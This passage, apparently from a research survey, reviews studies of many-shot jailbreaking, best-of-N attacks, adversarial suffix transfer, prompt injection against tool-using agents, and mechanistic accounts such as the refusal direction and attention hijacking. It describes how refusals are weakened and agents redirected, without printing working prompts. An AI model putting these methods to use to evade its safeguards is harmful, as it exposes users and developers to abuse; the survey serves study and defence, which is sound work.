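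Bayes' rule gives the size of each update. Suppose a reply comes either from a courteous character, who leaves out the greeting 20% of the time, or from a curt one, who leaves it out 80% of the time. Before any examples, the curt character has a probability of 0.1%, which is its prior. After one reply without a greeting, its probability is

(0.8 × 0.001) / (0.8 × 0.001 + 0.2 × 0.999) ≈ 0.4%

The curt character is four times as likely to give such a reply, so each one multiplies the odds of that character by four. The table shows how the curt character's probability grows, and what happens if training first makes that character a thousand times rarer.

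| Replies without a greeting | Prior of 1 in 1,000 | Prior of 1 in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| 1 | 0.4% | 0.0004% |
| 5 | 50.6% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 51.2% |
| 15 | over 99.9% | 99.9% |

Making the character a thousand times rarer costs an attacker only five more examples.

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, turned this reasoning into a formula that can compete with the power law. If r is the prior of the curt character, the probability that the next reply also lacks a greeting, after n that did, is

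(0.8ⁿ⁺¹ × r + 0.2ⁿ⁺¹ × (1 − r)) / (0.8ⁿ × r + 0.2ⁿ × (1 − r))

Their law has this form, but it multiplies n by a fitted number, because some examples are more informative than others.

The researchers first tested the Bayesian law on small models that they trained on artificial text from five random generators. Each generator supplied the same share of the text, so the true priors were equal, and the fitted priors came out roughly equal too. The Bayesian law, the power law and two variants all fitted whole curves about equally well. The researchers then fitted each formula to the first 5% of a curve and predicted the rest. The Bayesian law's typical error was 4.9% of the average probability, compared with 6.2% for the power law. A little extra training in favour of one generator changed the priors a lot but left intact most of what the models had learned about the other generators.

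The test was inconclusive on real chat models. Arora and colleagues used seven versions of Llama and Google's Gemma, with 1 billion to 405 billion weights, and questions that included harmful requests. The average errors of the four formulas ranged only from 16.0% to 16.8%, and most of the differences were not statistically significant.

Arora and colleagues also compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after Meta trained it to be a chatbot. That training lowered the fitted prior for harmful behaviour, but enough examples still brought the fitted probability of that behaviour close to its maximum. This is what the Bayesian account predicts. But the priors come from fitting the Bayesian formula, so they can't also be evidence that the formula is right. Arora and colleagues say that their results are compatible with Bayesian learning but do not prove it, since other formulas fit as well.

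### A theorem about long prompts

A year before Anthropic described many-shot jailbreaking, Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, had used similar reasoning to prove that a long enough prompt can bring out bad behaviour that training has made rare. They treat a model as a mixture of a badly behaved part and a well-behaved part:

P(text) = w × P_bad(text) + (1 − w) × P_good(text)

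Safety training makes w small. The attacker's prompt consists of sentences that the bad part is more likely to produce than the good part. Each sentence raises the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities by at least β on average. A prompt that makes the whole model behave like its bad part then exists with a length, in sentences, of

(1/β) × (log(1/w) + log(1/ε) + log 4)

Here ε is how close the model has to come to the bad part's behaviour, on a scale from −1 to +1. Suppose β is log 4, so each sentence multiplies the odds by about four, and ε is 0.1. The formula gives about 8 sentences when w is one in a thousand and about 13 when w is one in a million. The difference is again five, because the number of sentences depends on the logarithm of w.

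The paper extends the result to some common precautions. When a developer starts the prompt with an instruction to behave well, the attacker's text has to grow in proportion to the length of that instruction. In a conversation, the model's own refusals count as evidence for the good part, so the attacker has to outweigh them. Generating several responses and choosing the best-behaved one adds only the logarithm of the number of responses to the bracket.

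There is no known way to extract the bad part of a real model, so for their experiment the researchers fine-tuned a copy of Llama 2 13B Chat to behave disagreeably and used that as a stand-in. They then fed the original model longer and longer stretches of text from the copy. The original began to behave badly after about three sentences, close to what their fitted values of w and β implied. An instruction to behave well delayed this by about one sentence.

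The theorem applies only to models that meet three conditions, though people often summarize it as a proof that a long enough prompt can elicit any behaviour a model is capable of. The model must contain a part that behaves badly whatever the prompt, it must update on its context as Bayes' rule requires, and its good part must keep assigning low probability to the attacker's sentences, however many there are. Training could weaken the third condition. If a model were trained on conversations in which many harmful examples are followed by a refusal, its good part would assign such examples a higher probability, and each new one would do less to shift the odds toward the bad part.

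Even where the assumptions hold, the theorem covers only the next sentence, and a useful harmful answer usually takes many. The prompt in the proof is made from the bad part's own text, which a real attacker doesn't have, though the experiment suggests that an imitation may work. The theorem also doesn't account for a separate filter that checks the conversation. It gives a reason to expect longer prompts to be more dangerous, but it can't prove that a particular chatbot will comply.

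### Is the weakness the price of a useful ability?

The philosopher Raphaël Millière reached a similar conclusion through a different argument in *The Alignment Problem in Context* (2023), five months before Anthropic published its results. He argues that in-context learning works like temporary fine-tuning. Researchers had found signs that small experimental models process examples in a prompt much as training does, by reducing an error step by step, although their weights stay fixed. Fine-tuning on only 100 harmful question-and-answer pairs can remove a model's refusals almost completely. If examples in a prompt have a similar effect, they should be able to undo safety training too.

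On this view, a larger context window lets an attacker do more of this temporary training. Millière also drew a lesson for policy. Companies keep their models' weights secret partly to stop people from fine-tuning away the refusals, but secrecy matters less if a customer can get much the same result with a long prompt.

Millière concludes that the weakness comes from in-context learning, the ability that makes language models so versatile, so developers can't easily remove the weakness without damaging the ability. Millière's prediction about long prompts was a good one, but the claim that this trade-off is unavoidable has less support. Most of the evidence that in-context learning resembles training comes from toy models, as Millière acknowledges. And even if harmful and harmless learning use the same mechanism, a model might learn to translate from examples while ignoring examples of harmful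 compliance. Experiments are needed to find out whether developers can train a model to do this. Millière allows that the link between usefulness and vulnerability might disappear in larger models, but sees no good evidence that it will.

### A power law with no learning in it

Another kind of attack produces a very similar curve without in-context learning. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024), researchers sent a model many randomly altered versions of the same harmful request, each in a separate conversation, so the model couldn't learn from earlier attempts. They found no significant link between the alterations that worked and the content of the request. Yet the negative logarithm of the average success rate fell along a power law as the number of attempts grew.

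Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, pointed out that a power law is surprising here. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that k attempts all fail is (1 − p)ᵏ, which shrinks exponentially. They found that each of the 159 requests in the original study's data did follow an exponential curve.

The power law appears only in the average. Suppose the requests in a test have values of p spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average share that still fail after k attempts is then

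average of (1 − p)ᵏ = 1 / (k + 1)

which is very nearly a power law with an exponent of 1. A request with p = 0.5 has only a 0.1% chance of surviving 10 attempts, but the average over all requests is 9%. The easy requests have dropped out by then, and the ones that remain are mostly hard. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, a power law arises only if the test contains enough very hard requests, and that the proportion of these sets the exponent. This explains why Llama 3 8B was an exception in the original study. Every request eventually worked on it, so it lacked the very hard ones, and its curve fell faster than a power law.

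Averaging could have the same effect on the many-shot curve, because Anil and colleagues' formula describes an average over many questions. In the example of the curt character, once that character is ahead, each reply cuts the remaining doubt to about a quarter, which is much faster than a power law. But if some questions need far more examples than others, the average could still look like a power law. The simplified network with one attention head produces a power law even for a single question. Fitting the curve to one question at a time would help distinguish these explanations.

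Even the power law for repeated attempts may be only approximate. In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) tested five open models and found that the exponent drifts as the number of attempts grows, so a line that looks straight over a short range can bend over a longer one. Most many-shot experiments stop at a few hundred examples. Anil and colleagues' theory predicts matching power laws, but other processes can produce them too.

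### Long prompts without harmful examples

A better test of the theory is to change the content of a long prompt while keeping its length. If the model learns compliance from the examples, harmless text of the same length shouldn't weaken refusal. Kim and colleagues had already found that harmless examples, and even meaningless filler, sometimes weakened it.

*Jailbreaking in the Haystack* (Shah, Wu and colleagues, 2025) combined 80 harmful requests from HarmBench with long, harmless passages on related topics. The passages contained no examples of compliance and no answers to the requests. The table gives the percentage of requests each model answered, as judged by a trained classifier, and includes the paper's own test of many-shot jailbreaking.

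| Model | Little or no added text | Long harmless text | Many-shot jailbreaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23.7 | 58.8 | 45.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 23.7 | 42.5 | 22.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 23 | 29 | 50.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 58 | 54.5 | 12.5 |

On Llama and Qwen, harmless text weakened refusal more than harmful examples did, which in-context learning of compliance can't explain. Gemini's results fit Anil and colleagues' in-context learning theory much better, since harmful examples more than doubled its compliance rate and harmless text raised it only slightly.

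Mistral's results need a different explanation. With more harmless text in the prompt, it refused less often, but its rate of harmful answers also fell slightly. Shah and colleagues think the long prompt made the model worse at carrying out the task. A similar loss of ability might explain why Mistral gave harmful answers far less often under many-shot jailbreaking than without an attack, though the paper doesn't test this.

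When Shah and colleagues replaced the related passages with irrelevant text, the effect on Llama was much smaller, so length alone doesn't account for these results either. The effect also depended heavily on where in the prompt the request appeared. Shah and colleagues suggest that related text draws the model's attention away from the harmful request. They also suggest that a request inside a long document is unfamiliar to the model, because safety training mostly uses requests followed directly by a refusal. This second explanation is an example of mismatched generalization, one of the two weaknesses that Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt described in 2023.

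A many-shot prompt may therefore weaken refusal in two ways. Its examples can teach the model to comply, and its length can take the model outside the conditions in which its developers trained it to refuse. The best evidence for the effect of the examples is Anthropic's topic test, in which the choice of examples made a difference. Evidence for the effect of length comes mostly from small open models. The relative importance of the two effects seems to vary between models.

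More examples can also increase refusals. In *In-Context Representation Hijacking*, Yona, Sarid and colleagues (2025) studied a related attack that uses examples in the prompt, though not examples of compliance. On Gemma 3 27B, one example was enough to get harmful answers, and adding more led to more refusals. The researchers suggest that a single example made the harmful meaning strong enough to shape the answer but too weak to trigger a refusal, and that further examples made it strong enough to do both.

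## 2024 to 2026: how far suffixes transfer when others test them

Zou and colleagues measured transfer with only three suffixes, all built on models from the LLaMA family. Starting in 2024, other researchers repeated the experiment with more suffixes and more target models. Most found that a suffix often fails on a new model, especially one with thorough safety training.

### Thirteen open models

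Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, tested GCG suffixes on 13 open chatbots. They said little about closed models, because a company can change its model or filter prompts without telling anyone. They built the suffixes using three sets of source models that had worked in 2023: Vicuna-7B alone, two sizes of Vicuna, and those two plus two sizes of Guanaco. The search is partly random, so they built three suffixes for each set and averaged the results.

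Instead of a plain success rate, they reported the gain:

gain = success rate with the suffix − success rate without it

Koala-7B gave harmful answers to 32% of AdvBench requests without any attack. If a suffix raised this to 40%, the gain would be only 8 percentage points. Negative gains counted as zero.

The mean gain was zero on Gemma-7B, Llama 2 7B and Starling-7B-β, a chatbot built on Mistral 7B, but some suffixes did transfer to MPT-7B-Chat and Guanaco-7B. The zeros are more striking because the researchers tested the suffixes on the same 25 requests they had used to build them, which should have made success easier.

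They then built suffixes on the resistant models themselves. These didn't transfer reliably either, even between the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2. But many of them barely worked on the model they were built on, so those are a poor test of transfer. On Llama 2 13B the average gain was 4 points, and two of the three suffixes built on it produced no harmful answers after 24 hours of searching.

### Learning to refuse from examples or from comparisons

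Six of the 13 models, two versions each of Gemma, Llama 2 and Starling, resisted much better than most of the others. Their developers had trained them for safety on comparisons between better and worse answers, some with reinforcement learning from human feedback and others with direct preference optimization, which adjusts the model on the comparisons without training a separate scoring model. The other seven models had learned to refuse only by imitating example answers.

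Meade and colleagues tested this difference by fine-tuning the base version of Llama 2 7B on answers written by the chat version. The copy gave harmful answers to 0.2% of ordinary harmful requests on average, and the chat version gave none. Yet GCG broke the copy within the first few steps of the search, while the chat version was much harder to break. Since the two models had the same base and nearly the same refusal rate, how reliably a model refuses plain requests is a poor guide to how well it resists attack.

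The results for Starling are less convincing. *HarmBench* found a Starling model easy to break, and the model complied with 65% of harmful requests even without an attack. Both Starling models in the 13-model study, however, refused every AdvBench request, probably because Meade and colleagues gave them the system prompt written for Llama 2, which includes an instruction to avoid harmful, unethical or illegal content. They gave the same prompt to OpenChat-3.5, which resisted suffixes better than most models that had learned only from examples.

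The system prompt can't explain everything, though. The fine-tuned copy of Llama 2 was trained with that prompt and was still easy to jailbreak, and Gemma resisted attacks without any system prompt.

### Why the results differ from those of 2023

Meade and colleagues didn't dispute the original figures. When they used the 2023 method, choosing AdvBench requests at random and judging responses by phrase matching, their suffixes did about as well on four open models as those of Zou and colleagues. They also reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5, but found little transfer to GPT-4.

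Part of the gap comes from the judge, because for their main results they replaced phrase matching with Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier. *HarmBench* tested several judges on harmless paragraphs unrelated to the request. Phrase matching correctly rejected only 28% of them, while Llama Guard rejected 99%. A nonsense suffix can easily produce such an irrelevant reply, which phrase matching may then count as a successful attack.

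Llama Guard also misjudged replies that began with a refusal and then complied, getting only about half of them right. Over a mixed set of replies, it agreed with human labels 66.9% of the time, slightly less often than phrase matching (69.9%) and far less often than *HarmBench*'s own classifier (93.2%). A few attacks may therefore have succeeded in some of the cases where the measured gain was zero.

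Meade and colleagues also used different requests, 50 from AdvBench that other researchers had selected for variety, so a suffix could benefit less from near-duplicates. The choice of target models mattered too, because the gain varied widely between models even with the same judge and requests, and few of the open models tested in 2023 had strong safety training.

Luck also affected the results. Zou and colleagues reported that one suffix built on Llama 2 7B worked on 84% of new requests. Meade and colleagues built three such suffixes. Even when success was judged by phrase matching, the best worked on 59.7% of requests and the average was 38.0%.

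Their paper claims that GCG doesn't reliably (in most runs of the search) find suffixes that transfer to models with preference training, and that the suffixes it finds don't work consistently (on most other models). It doesn't claim that such transfer is impossible. This is a fair criticism of the 2023 paper's title, but it is less reassuring for a company, because an attacker can run the search many times and needs only one suffix that works.

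### Transfer to closed models, with the baseline subtracted

*HarmBench* included closed models among its targets. It wasn't fully independent of the original work, since Andy Zou and Zifan Wang took part in both. The researchers built suffixes on four models at once, two sizes of Llama 2 and two of Vicuna. They also sent each target the requests without suffixes, so readers can calculate how much the suffixes added. The table gives percentages for requests in the style of AdvBench.

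| Target model | Bare request | With transferred suffix | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (June 2023) | 16.5 | 45.6 | 29.1 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 10.0 | 14.0 | 4.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023) | 7.0 | 21.0 | 14.0 |
| Claude 1 | 1.5 | 11.0 | 9.5 |
| Claude 2 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Gemini Pro | 11.5 | 15.6 | 4.1 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.0 | 15.2 | 15.2 |

GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 2 showed much the same pattern as in the 13-model study and the original paper. The newer GPT-4 Turbo was easier to break than GPT-4, so transfer didn't weaken with every release. The Claude and Gemini APIs had filters that the researchers couldn't turn off, so the figures for those models may reflect the filters as much as the models themselves.

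Llama 2 70B never complied with requests that had no suffix, but suffixes built partly on smaller Llama 2 models worked 15% of the time. Meade and colleagues had found no reliable transfer within this family. Using four source models may have helped, and so may including Vicuna, which was much easier to jailbreak.

Readable prompts often transferred better than suffixes. In an attack called TAP, one language model writes prompts and refines them based on the target's responses. Prompts that TAP developed against GPT-4 succeeded 79.9% of the time on GPT-3.5 Turbo and 32.7% on Gemini Pro, well above the suffixes' rates, but never worked on Claude.

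*HarmBench* also found no link between size and robustness within six model families, whose models ranged from 7 to 70 billion weights. The transferred suffixes worked on 16.8% of requests for the smallest Llama 2 model, 13.0% for the middle one and 15.2% for the largest. The differences between families were far larger. Vicuna 7B, a fine-tuned version of Llama 2, complied 83.7% of the time. The researchers concluded that training data and methods matter much more than size. They didn't test many-shot jailbreaking, so their result doesn't contradict the finding that larger Claude models learned faster from harmful examples.

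### A suffix as a starting point

A suffix that fails on a new model might still save an attacker some work. In *Advancing Adversarial Suffix Transfer Learning on Aligned Large Language Models*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2024) first searched for a suffix that made one model begin its answer with a word such as "Sure". They then continued the search on a second model, aiming for a complete opening sentence.

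Suffixes that were started on three other models and finished on Llama 2 7B succeeded on 25% to 30% of new requests. Ordinary GCG, with the same total of 500 steps, succeeded on 19.5%. But the rate was 39.0% when both stages used Llama 2, so much of the improvement probably came from splitting the search in two and not from transfer. The second stage also needs the target's weights, so this method can't be used on closed models.

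### Images that break one model and no other

*Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, 2024) found that images optimized to jailbreak the models under attack had almost no effect on other models, although transfer was one of the best-known properties of adversarial images. The researchers tested more than 40 open models that accept pictures. They adjusted the pixels of an image until a model gave harmful answers to many different requests, and this worked on every model they attacked, usually in under 500 steps.

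The images transferred no better between models that shared a language model or an image-processing network. When the search targeted eight models at once, it found an image that broke all eight as quickly as it had found one for a single model, but that image failed on every model outside the group.

Partial transfer appeared only between near-identical models. In one test, the researchers took several copies of the same model and trained some of them on extra data. An image built on one copy raised another model's score for harmful and useful answers from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% on the copy it was built on. Images built on eight such similar models could bring the score near its maximum, but an attacker would rarely have eight models that similar to a company's private one.

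Schaeffer and colleagues conjecture that images give the search too much freedom. GCG chooses among at most about 10¹⁰⁰ suffixes of 20 tokens, whereas the number of possible images has nearly two million digits. With so many options, the search can easily find an image that exploits quirks of the models under attack. The conjecture fits the speed with which the search broke eight models at once, but it doesn't explain why images transfer so much better between ordinary classifiers. The researchers stress that better search methods might still find transferable images.

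### Newer models and a different kind of attack

In June 2026, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr published *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, which measured transfer to much newer models. They used prompt injection to attack agents, chatbots that can use tools such as email and banking software. In these attacks, the attacker hides an instruction in something the agent will read, such as a web page or a calendar entry, and hopes the agent will carry it out.

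The attack succeeds if the agent follows a hidden instruction from someone other than its user. That instruction may ask for something ordinary, such as sending an email, which the agent would do if its user asked. The attack therefore does not test refusal, and a model could be good at refusing harmful requests and poor at ignoring hidden instructions, or the other way round.

The researchers used GCG to find 15 tokens to put before the instruction and 15 to put after it. They built these strings on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and tried them on seven other models. The table shows how often, in percent, the agent carried out the attacker's instruction.

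| Target model | String built for one task | String built for many tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (source) | 61.3 | 47.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7 | 36.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4 | 29.6 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 21.7 | 22.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9 | 7.7 |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | below 2 | below 2 |

Scoring errors can't explain such a large drop between model families, because software checked whether the email had gone out or the money had moved. Model size alone doesn't explain it either, because the attack still worked fairly often on a Qwen model with almost 60 times as many weights as the source model.

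The rates within the Qwen family may overstate how well the attack transfers. Hofer and colleagues tested only strings that had already worked on Qwen3-4B, and their table doesn't subtract a baseline. On Qwen3-4B, the instruction without any added tokens succeeded about 25% of the time in a workplace chat program and 20% in banking, though almost never in the other two settings. Some of the apparent transfer to larger Qwen models may therefore come from the instruction itself.

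The low success rates on other model families don't show that these models are safe from the method. The strings came from a single source model, and the researchers acknowledge that using several might help. Their search was also weak, since choosing replacement tokens at random worked about as well as following the gradient. TAP, which could query GPT-5 directly, succeeded at prompt injection against it in nearly 5% of attempts.

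### Conflicting results on refusals in 2026

Two improved versions of GCG were again tested on refusals, both with Vicuna-7B as the source model. *TAO-Attack* (2026) built one suffix on 25 requests and reached an 82% success rate on GPT-3.5 Turbo. Its rates on GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Gemini 2 Flash were higher than GCG's but still low.

*SlotGCG* (2026), which also optimizes where in the prompt the tokens go, reports much better transfer. It tested 388 requests on GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and found success rates similar to or higher than those reported for GCG's universal suffixes. This is the best evidence that such attacks can still transfer from an old open model to a fairly recent closed one. Placing tokens throughout the prompt may explain why it did better on Gemini than *TAO-Attack*, but the two papers also used different requests.

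For *SALSA*, Rajput and colleagues (2026) collected 1,686 suffixes built on small versions of Gemma, Qwen and Llama, and trained a generator to produce similar ones. The generated suffixes jailbroke GPT-3.5 Turbo on 99 of 100 AdvBench requests and GPT-4o on 45. A request counted as a success if any one of many generated suffixes worked on it, so even suffixes that rarely work could produce a high success rate. The results show what an attacker can achieve with many tries, but little about how well a typical suffix transfers.

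One explanation for GPT-3.5's weakness in 2023 was that Vicuna had been trained on ChatGPT's answers. *SALSA* reached its 99% on GPT-3.5 without using Vicuna as a source model, so GPT-3.5 may simply have been easy to break.

Open models also still differ widely in how vulnerable they are to transferred attacks. In *AnchorRep*, Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues (2026) tried 100 attacks from each of 20 source models on five targets. Attacks from other models succeeded 36% of the time on Mistral-7B, the most vulnerable target. In a smaller test, switching to requests from *HarmBench* and five source models cut the measured rate on Mistral-7B by two thirds, to 11.8%.

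### What is left of "universal and transferable"

The claim that a suffix can be universal, or work on many requests, has held up fairly well. Meade and colleagues took suffixes they had fitted to 25 AdvBench requests and tried them on other subjects, including hate speech and arguments about controversial topics. On models whose only training in refusal came from examples, the suffixes worked on most of these subjects nearly as well as on new AdvBench requests. They were less effective on one set of questions. All the requests were short, so the suffixes might do worse on longer ones. The agent experiments also support universality. On Qwen3-4B, strings built for many tasks succeeded 24.1% of the time, compared with 23.0% for strings built for one task, and they kept more of their success on larger Qwen models.

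Suffixes do transfer between models, but much less dependably. They have transferred repeatedly to GPT-3.5, to models with weak safety training and within some model families. A single suffix from a small open model usually does little against a well-defended model from another family, although *SlotGCG* is an exception. An attacker who can try hundreds of suffixes has a better chance of success than the average rate for a single suffix.

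The later work shows that a suffix that breaks one chatbot can't be assumed likely to break another, but it doesn't establish that transfer to leading models has ended. The clearest low figures, for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, come from prompt injection with one small source model, and both targets date from 2025.

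## 2024 to 2026: what models share that lets a suffix transfer

When a suffix built on one model works on another, the two models must share some weakness, because the search had no access to the second model. Researchers have looked for this weakness in the models' training data, internal activations, and safety training, and in how they process the end of a prompt. A full explanation also has to cover the many cases in which a suffix fails on a new model.

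### Training on another model's answers

The simplest explanation is that Vicuna picked up some of ChatGPT's weaknesses by training on its answers, as Zou and colleagues suggested for GPT-3.5. This explanation resembles Ilyas and colleagues' account of the fragile features that image classifiers share.

If suffixes transfer because one model was trained on another's answers, the suffixes that Zou and colleagues built on models trained on Claude's answers should have worked especially well on Claude. But the published comparison averages results over several closed models, so it doesn't show whether they did.

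The explanation fits poorly with two results. The 2023 suffixes worked on PaLM-2, though Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's responses and not PaLM-2's, and *SALSA* succeeded on GPT-3.5 without using Vicuna.

In 2025, Angell and colleagues tested this directly by training a source model on the target's answers and checking whether its suffixes then transferred better. The test was part of a wider study of how alike models are.

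### Measuring how alike two models are

Each layer of a language model turns every token into a list of numbers, called activations. The list at the last token of a prompt can represent the whole prompt. Angell and colleagues compared models by looking at which prompts have similar lists within each model. Lists from different models can't be compared directly, because they differ in length and the tenth number in one has no connection to the tenth number in another.

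Suppose there are four prompts, asking for a bread recipe, a cake recipe, a poem and a song. In model A, the two recipes are each other's nearest neighbours, and so are the poem and the song. Model B is the same except that the song's nearest neighbour is the cake recipe. Each model has four links from a prompt to its neighbour. Three of the links occur in both models, and there are five different links in total, so

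similarity = links in both models / links in either model = 3 / 5 = 0.6

The researchers used 10,000 harmless instructions and the 100 nearest neighbours of each. Using harmless instructions meant that two models wouldn't look alike just because both refused the same requests. Two models that arranged the prompts at random would score about 0.005, and real pairs rarely scored above 0.5.

They then measured transfer between 20 open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, giving 380 source-target pairs. They applied 33 jailbreak methods to 313 harmful requests, producing 10,329 attack prompts, so the results cover much more than suffixes. For each pair, they scored how well an attack's strength on the source predicted whether it would work on the target. The score is the chance that an attack that worked on the target was stronger on the source than one that failed. Guessing would give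 0.5 and perfect prediction 1.

Pairs of very similar models never had low scores. Some dissimilar pairs also had high scores, so strength on the source model can predict transfer well even when the representations differ. The link between similarity and prediction was stronger among models with at least 14 billion weights, but only six of the 20 models are that large, and three of those are versions of Llama 3 with 70 billion weights. Close relatives share much of their training, which could make their representations and their weaknesses similar for separate reasons.

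The score also doesn't measure how often attacks transfer. Even if the strongest attacks on the source model are the most likely to work on the target, they might still fail most of the time.

### Making a source model resemble its target

To test whether similarity causes transfer, Angell and colleagues used distillation to change how similar two models were. In distillation, one model (the student) learns to imitate the answers of another (the teacher). The researchers used the student as the source model for the attacks and the teacher as the target. Qwen 2.5 7B learned from Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 3B from Qwen 2.5 7B, and Qwen 2.5 14B from Gemma 2 27B.

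The students trained on their teachers' answers to 52,000 instructions, all of them harmless. The researchers also added 5,120 of each student's own refusals so that the student wouldn't forget how to refuse.

Similarity rose quickly and then levelled off. The student that learned from Gemma had the largest increase, from 0.28 to 0.42. Attacks that were strong on the student also became more successful on the teacher, in all three student-teacher pairs and at every level of strength tested. In a second test, the researchers ran GCG on each student before and after distillation, and the suffixes built afterwards always transferred better.

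This is good causal evidence that training one model on another's harmless answers makes it a better source of attacks on that other model. It supports the 2023 suggestion about Vicuna, whose developers had similarly trained it on ChatGPT's answers. It also suggests that an attacker could prepare to attack a closed model by asking it only harmless questions, although all three teacher models here were open.

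The evidence that similar representations cause transfer is weaker. Training a student model to imitate a teacher changes many things at once, including the student's style and how it begins an answer. Transfer also didn't rise in step with similarity. The researchers think this is because they measured similarity at only one layer. Training a student on a third model's answers would help test the explanation. If that student's attacks on the original teacher improved just as much, resemblance to the teacher couldn't be the cause.

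Angell and colleagues conclude that jailbreaks exploit a flaw in the models' representations, not just gaps in safety training. Their experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations, because a student model that resembles its teacher may have the same gaps in its safety training.

### The refusal direction

Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, examined what a successful suffix does to the activations of the model it breaks. They relied on the refusal direction, which Andy Arditi and colleagues had described in 2024. It is a difference between two averages, taken at the last token of each prompt:

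refusal direction = average activations for harmful requests − average activations for harmless requests

Real models have thousands of activations per token, but two are enough for an example. If the average is (5, 2) for harmful requests and (1, 2) for harmless ones, the refusal direction is their difference, (4, 0). Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results gives a score for how strongly a request lines up with that direction. A harmful request with activations (6, 3) scores 6 × 4 + 3 × 0 = 24. If adding a suffix changes the activations to (2, 6), the score drops to 8, so the suffix has pushed the request 16 points away from refusal. It has also moved the second number by 3, a sideways shift that doesn't affect the score.

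Arditi and colleagues showed that this direction helps control refusal. Subtracting it from a model's activations made the model refuse fewer harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones.

Ball and colleagues ran GCG on four open models with 1 to 13 billion weights. They ran it 100 times for each of 100 harmful requests, which gave them 10,000 suffixes per model. Then they tried every suffix on the 99 requests it was not built for, or 990,000 combinations per model.

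The table compares two possible predictors of success on a new request. Each figure is the number by which the odds of success are multiplied when the predictor rises by one standard deviation, a typical amount of variation. A figure of 1 would mean no effect.

| Model | Push away from refusal | Similarity of the new request to the original |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 13 | 1.9 |
| Vicuna 13B | 18 | 1.1 |
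| Llama 2 7B | 35 | 1.9 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 3.6 | 1.3 |

The push was a far better predictor on every model. Similarity between the requests explained less than 5% of the variation in success. Some suffixes failed on the request they were built for but worked on others. This helps explain universal suffixes, since a suffix that weakens refusal in general doesn't need to suit the topic. Once the researchers accounted for the push, a larger sideways shift went with more success on two models and less on the other two.

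These are correlations, and the push might be a result of the jailbreak's success. A model that is about to comply may have activations like those for a harmless request, whatever led it to comply. The researchers therefore changed GCG's loss to reward a larger push and tested the change on Llama 3.2. At the best of six settings, the share of combinations that succeeded rose from 1.4% to 2.1%, but at two others it fell below the original rate. They also reworded requests to change how strongly they lined up with the refusal direction. Requests that lined up more were harder to jailbreak, but the correlations were weak (−0.08 on Qwen and −0.18 on Llama 3.2). Both results are in the expected direction, but the effects are small.

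Ball and colleagues also tested transfer between Llama 3.2 and Qwen. Suffixes built on Llama 3.2 worked better on Qwen than those built on Qwen did on Llama 3.2. The push predicted success on Qwen, but too few attacks succeeded on Llama 3.2 to show what predicted success there.

A likely reason for this difference is that Llama 3.2 is harder to break, so a suffix strong enough to work on it is often more than strong enough for Qwen. Similarity between the two models can't explain the difference, because it is the same in both directions.

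Each model also has its own refusal direction, computed from its own activations. Ball and colleagues show what a successful suffix does inside a model, but they don't show why the same nonsense string would do it in two different models.

### How a suffix crowds out the request

*Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif, 2025) traced an earlier step in the process. A few tokens just before the answer mark the start of the assistant's turn, and the model chooses its first word from the activations at the last of these tokens. Only attention can carry information from the request and the suffix to that token.

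The researchers mainly studied Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. They built 1,200 suffixes, each for a single request, and tried them on 741 requests. Most worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the best worked on 20% to 60%.

They then took 1,000 successful attacks and blocked attention from the suffix to different parts of the text that followed. Blocking attention to the tokens just before the answer stopped nearly every attack, while blocking it to the answer itself only occasionally did. For 300 requests, they also took a failed attack and replaced the attention output at those few tokens with the output from a successful attack. Most of the failed attacks then worked. Both experiments are strong causal evidence that a suffix acts mainly through the last few tokens before the answer.

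To measure a suffix's influence, Ben-Tov and colleagues divided the attention output at the last token into contributions from each part of the prompt that add up to 1. They call the effect of GCG suffixes hijacking. These suffixes contributed about one and a half times as much as other added text, including a hand-written jailbreak, and the harmful request's contribution almost disappeared.

Suffixes that worked on more requests tended to hijack more strongly, with a rank correlation of 0.55 at the layer where the link was strongest. The link also held among failed attacks alone, so strong hijacking isn't just a by-product of success.

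Rewarding this kind of attention during the search raised the average share of requests a suffix worked on from 11% to 21% on Gemma 2 and from 2% to 9% on Llama 3.1 8B. The gain on Qwen 2.5 1.5B was small, from 35% to 39%. Weakening the strongest attention links reduced the success rate of a set of GCG attacks from 60% to between 9% and 24% on the three models.

This account fits well with the findings about the refusal direction. If little information about the harmful request reaches the last token, the activations there should look less like those for a harmful request, which is the shift that Ball and colleagues measured. But Ben-Tov and colleagues studied transfer between requests on the same model and didn't test whether the strongest hijackers also transfer best to other models.

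### More than an agreeable opening

Qi and colleagues found that safety training can be shallow, mostly affecting the first few tokens of a response. This could also help a suffix transfer. If many developers train refusals this way, their models share a weak point, and a suffix only needs to get each model to start its response with "Sure".

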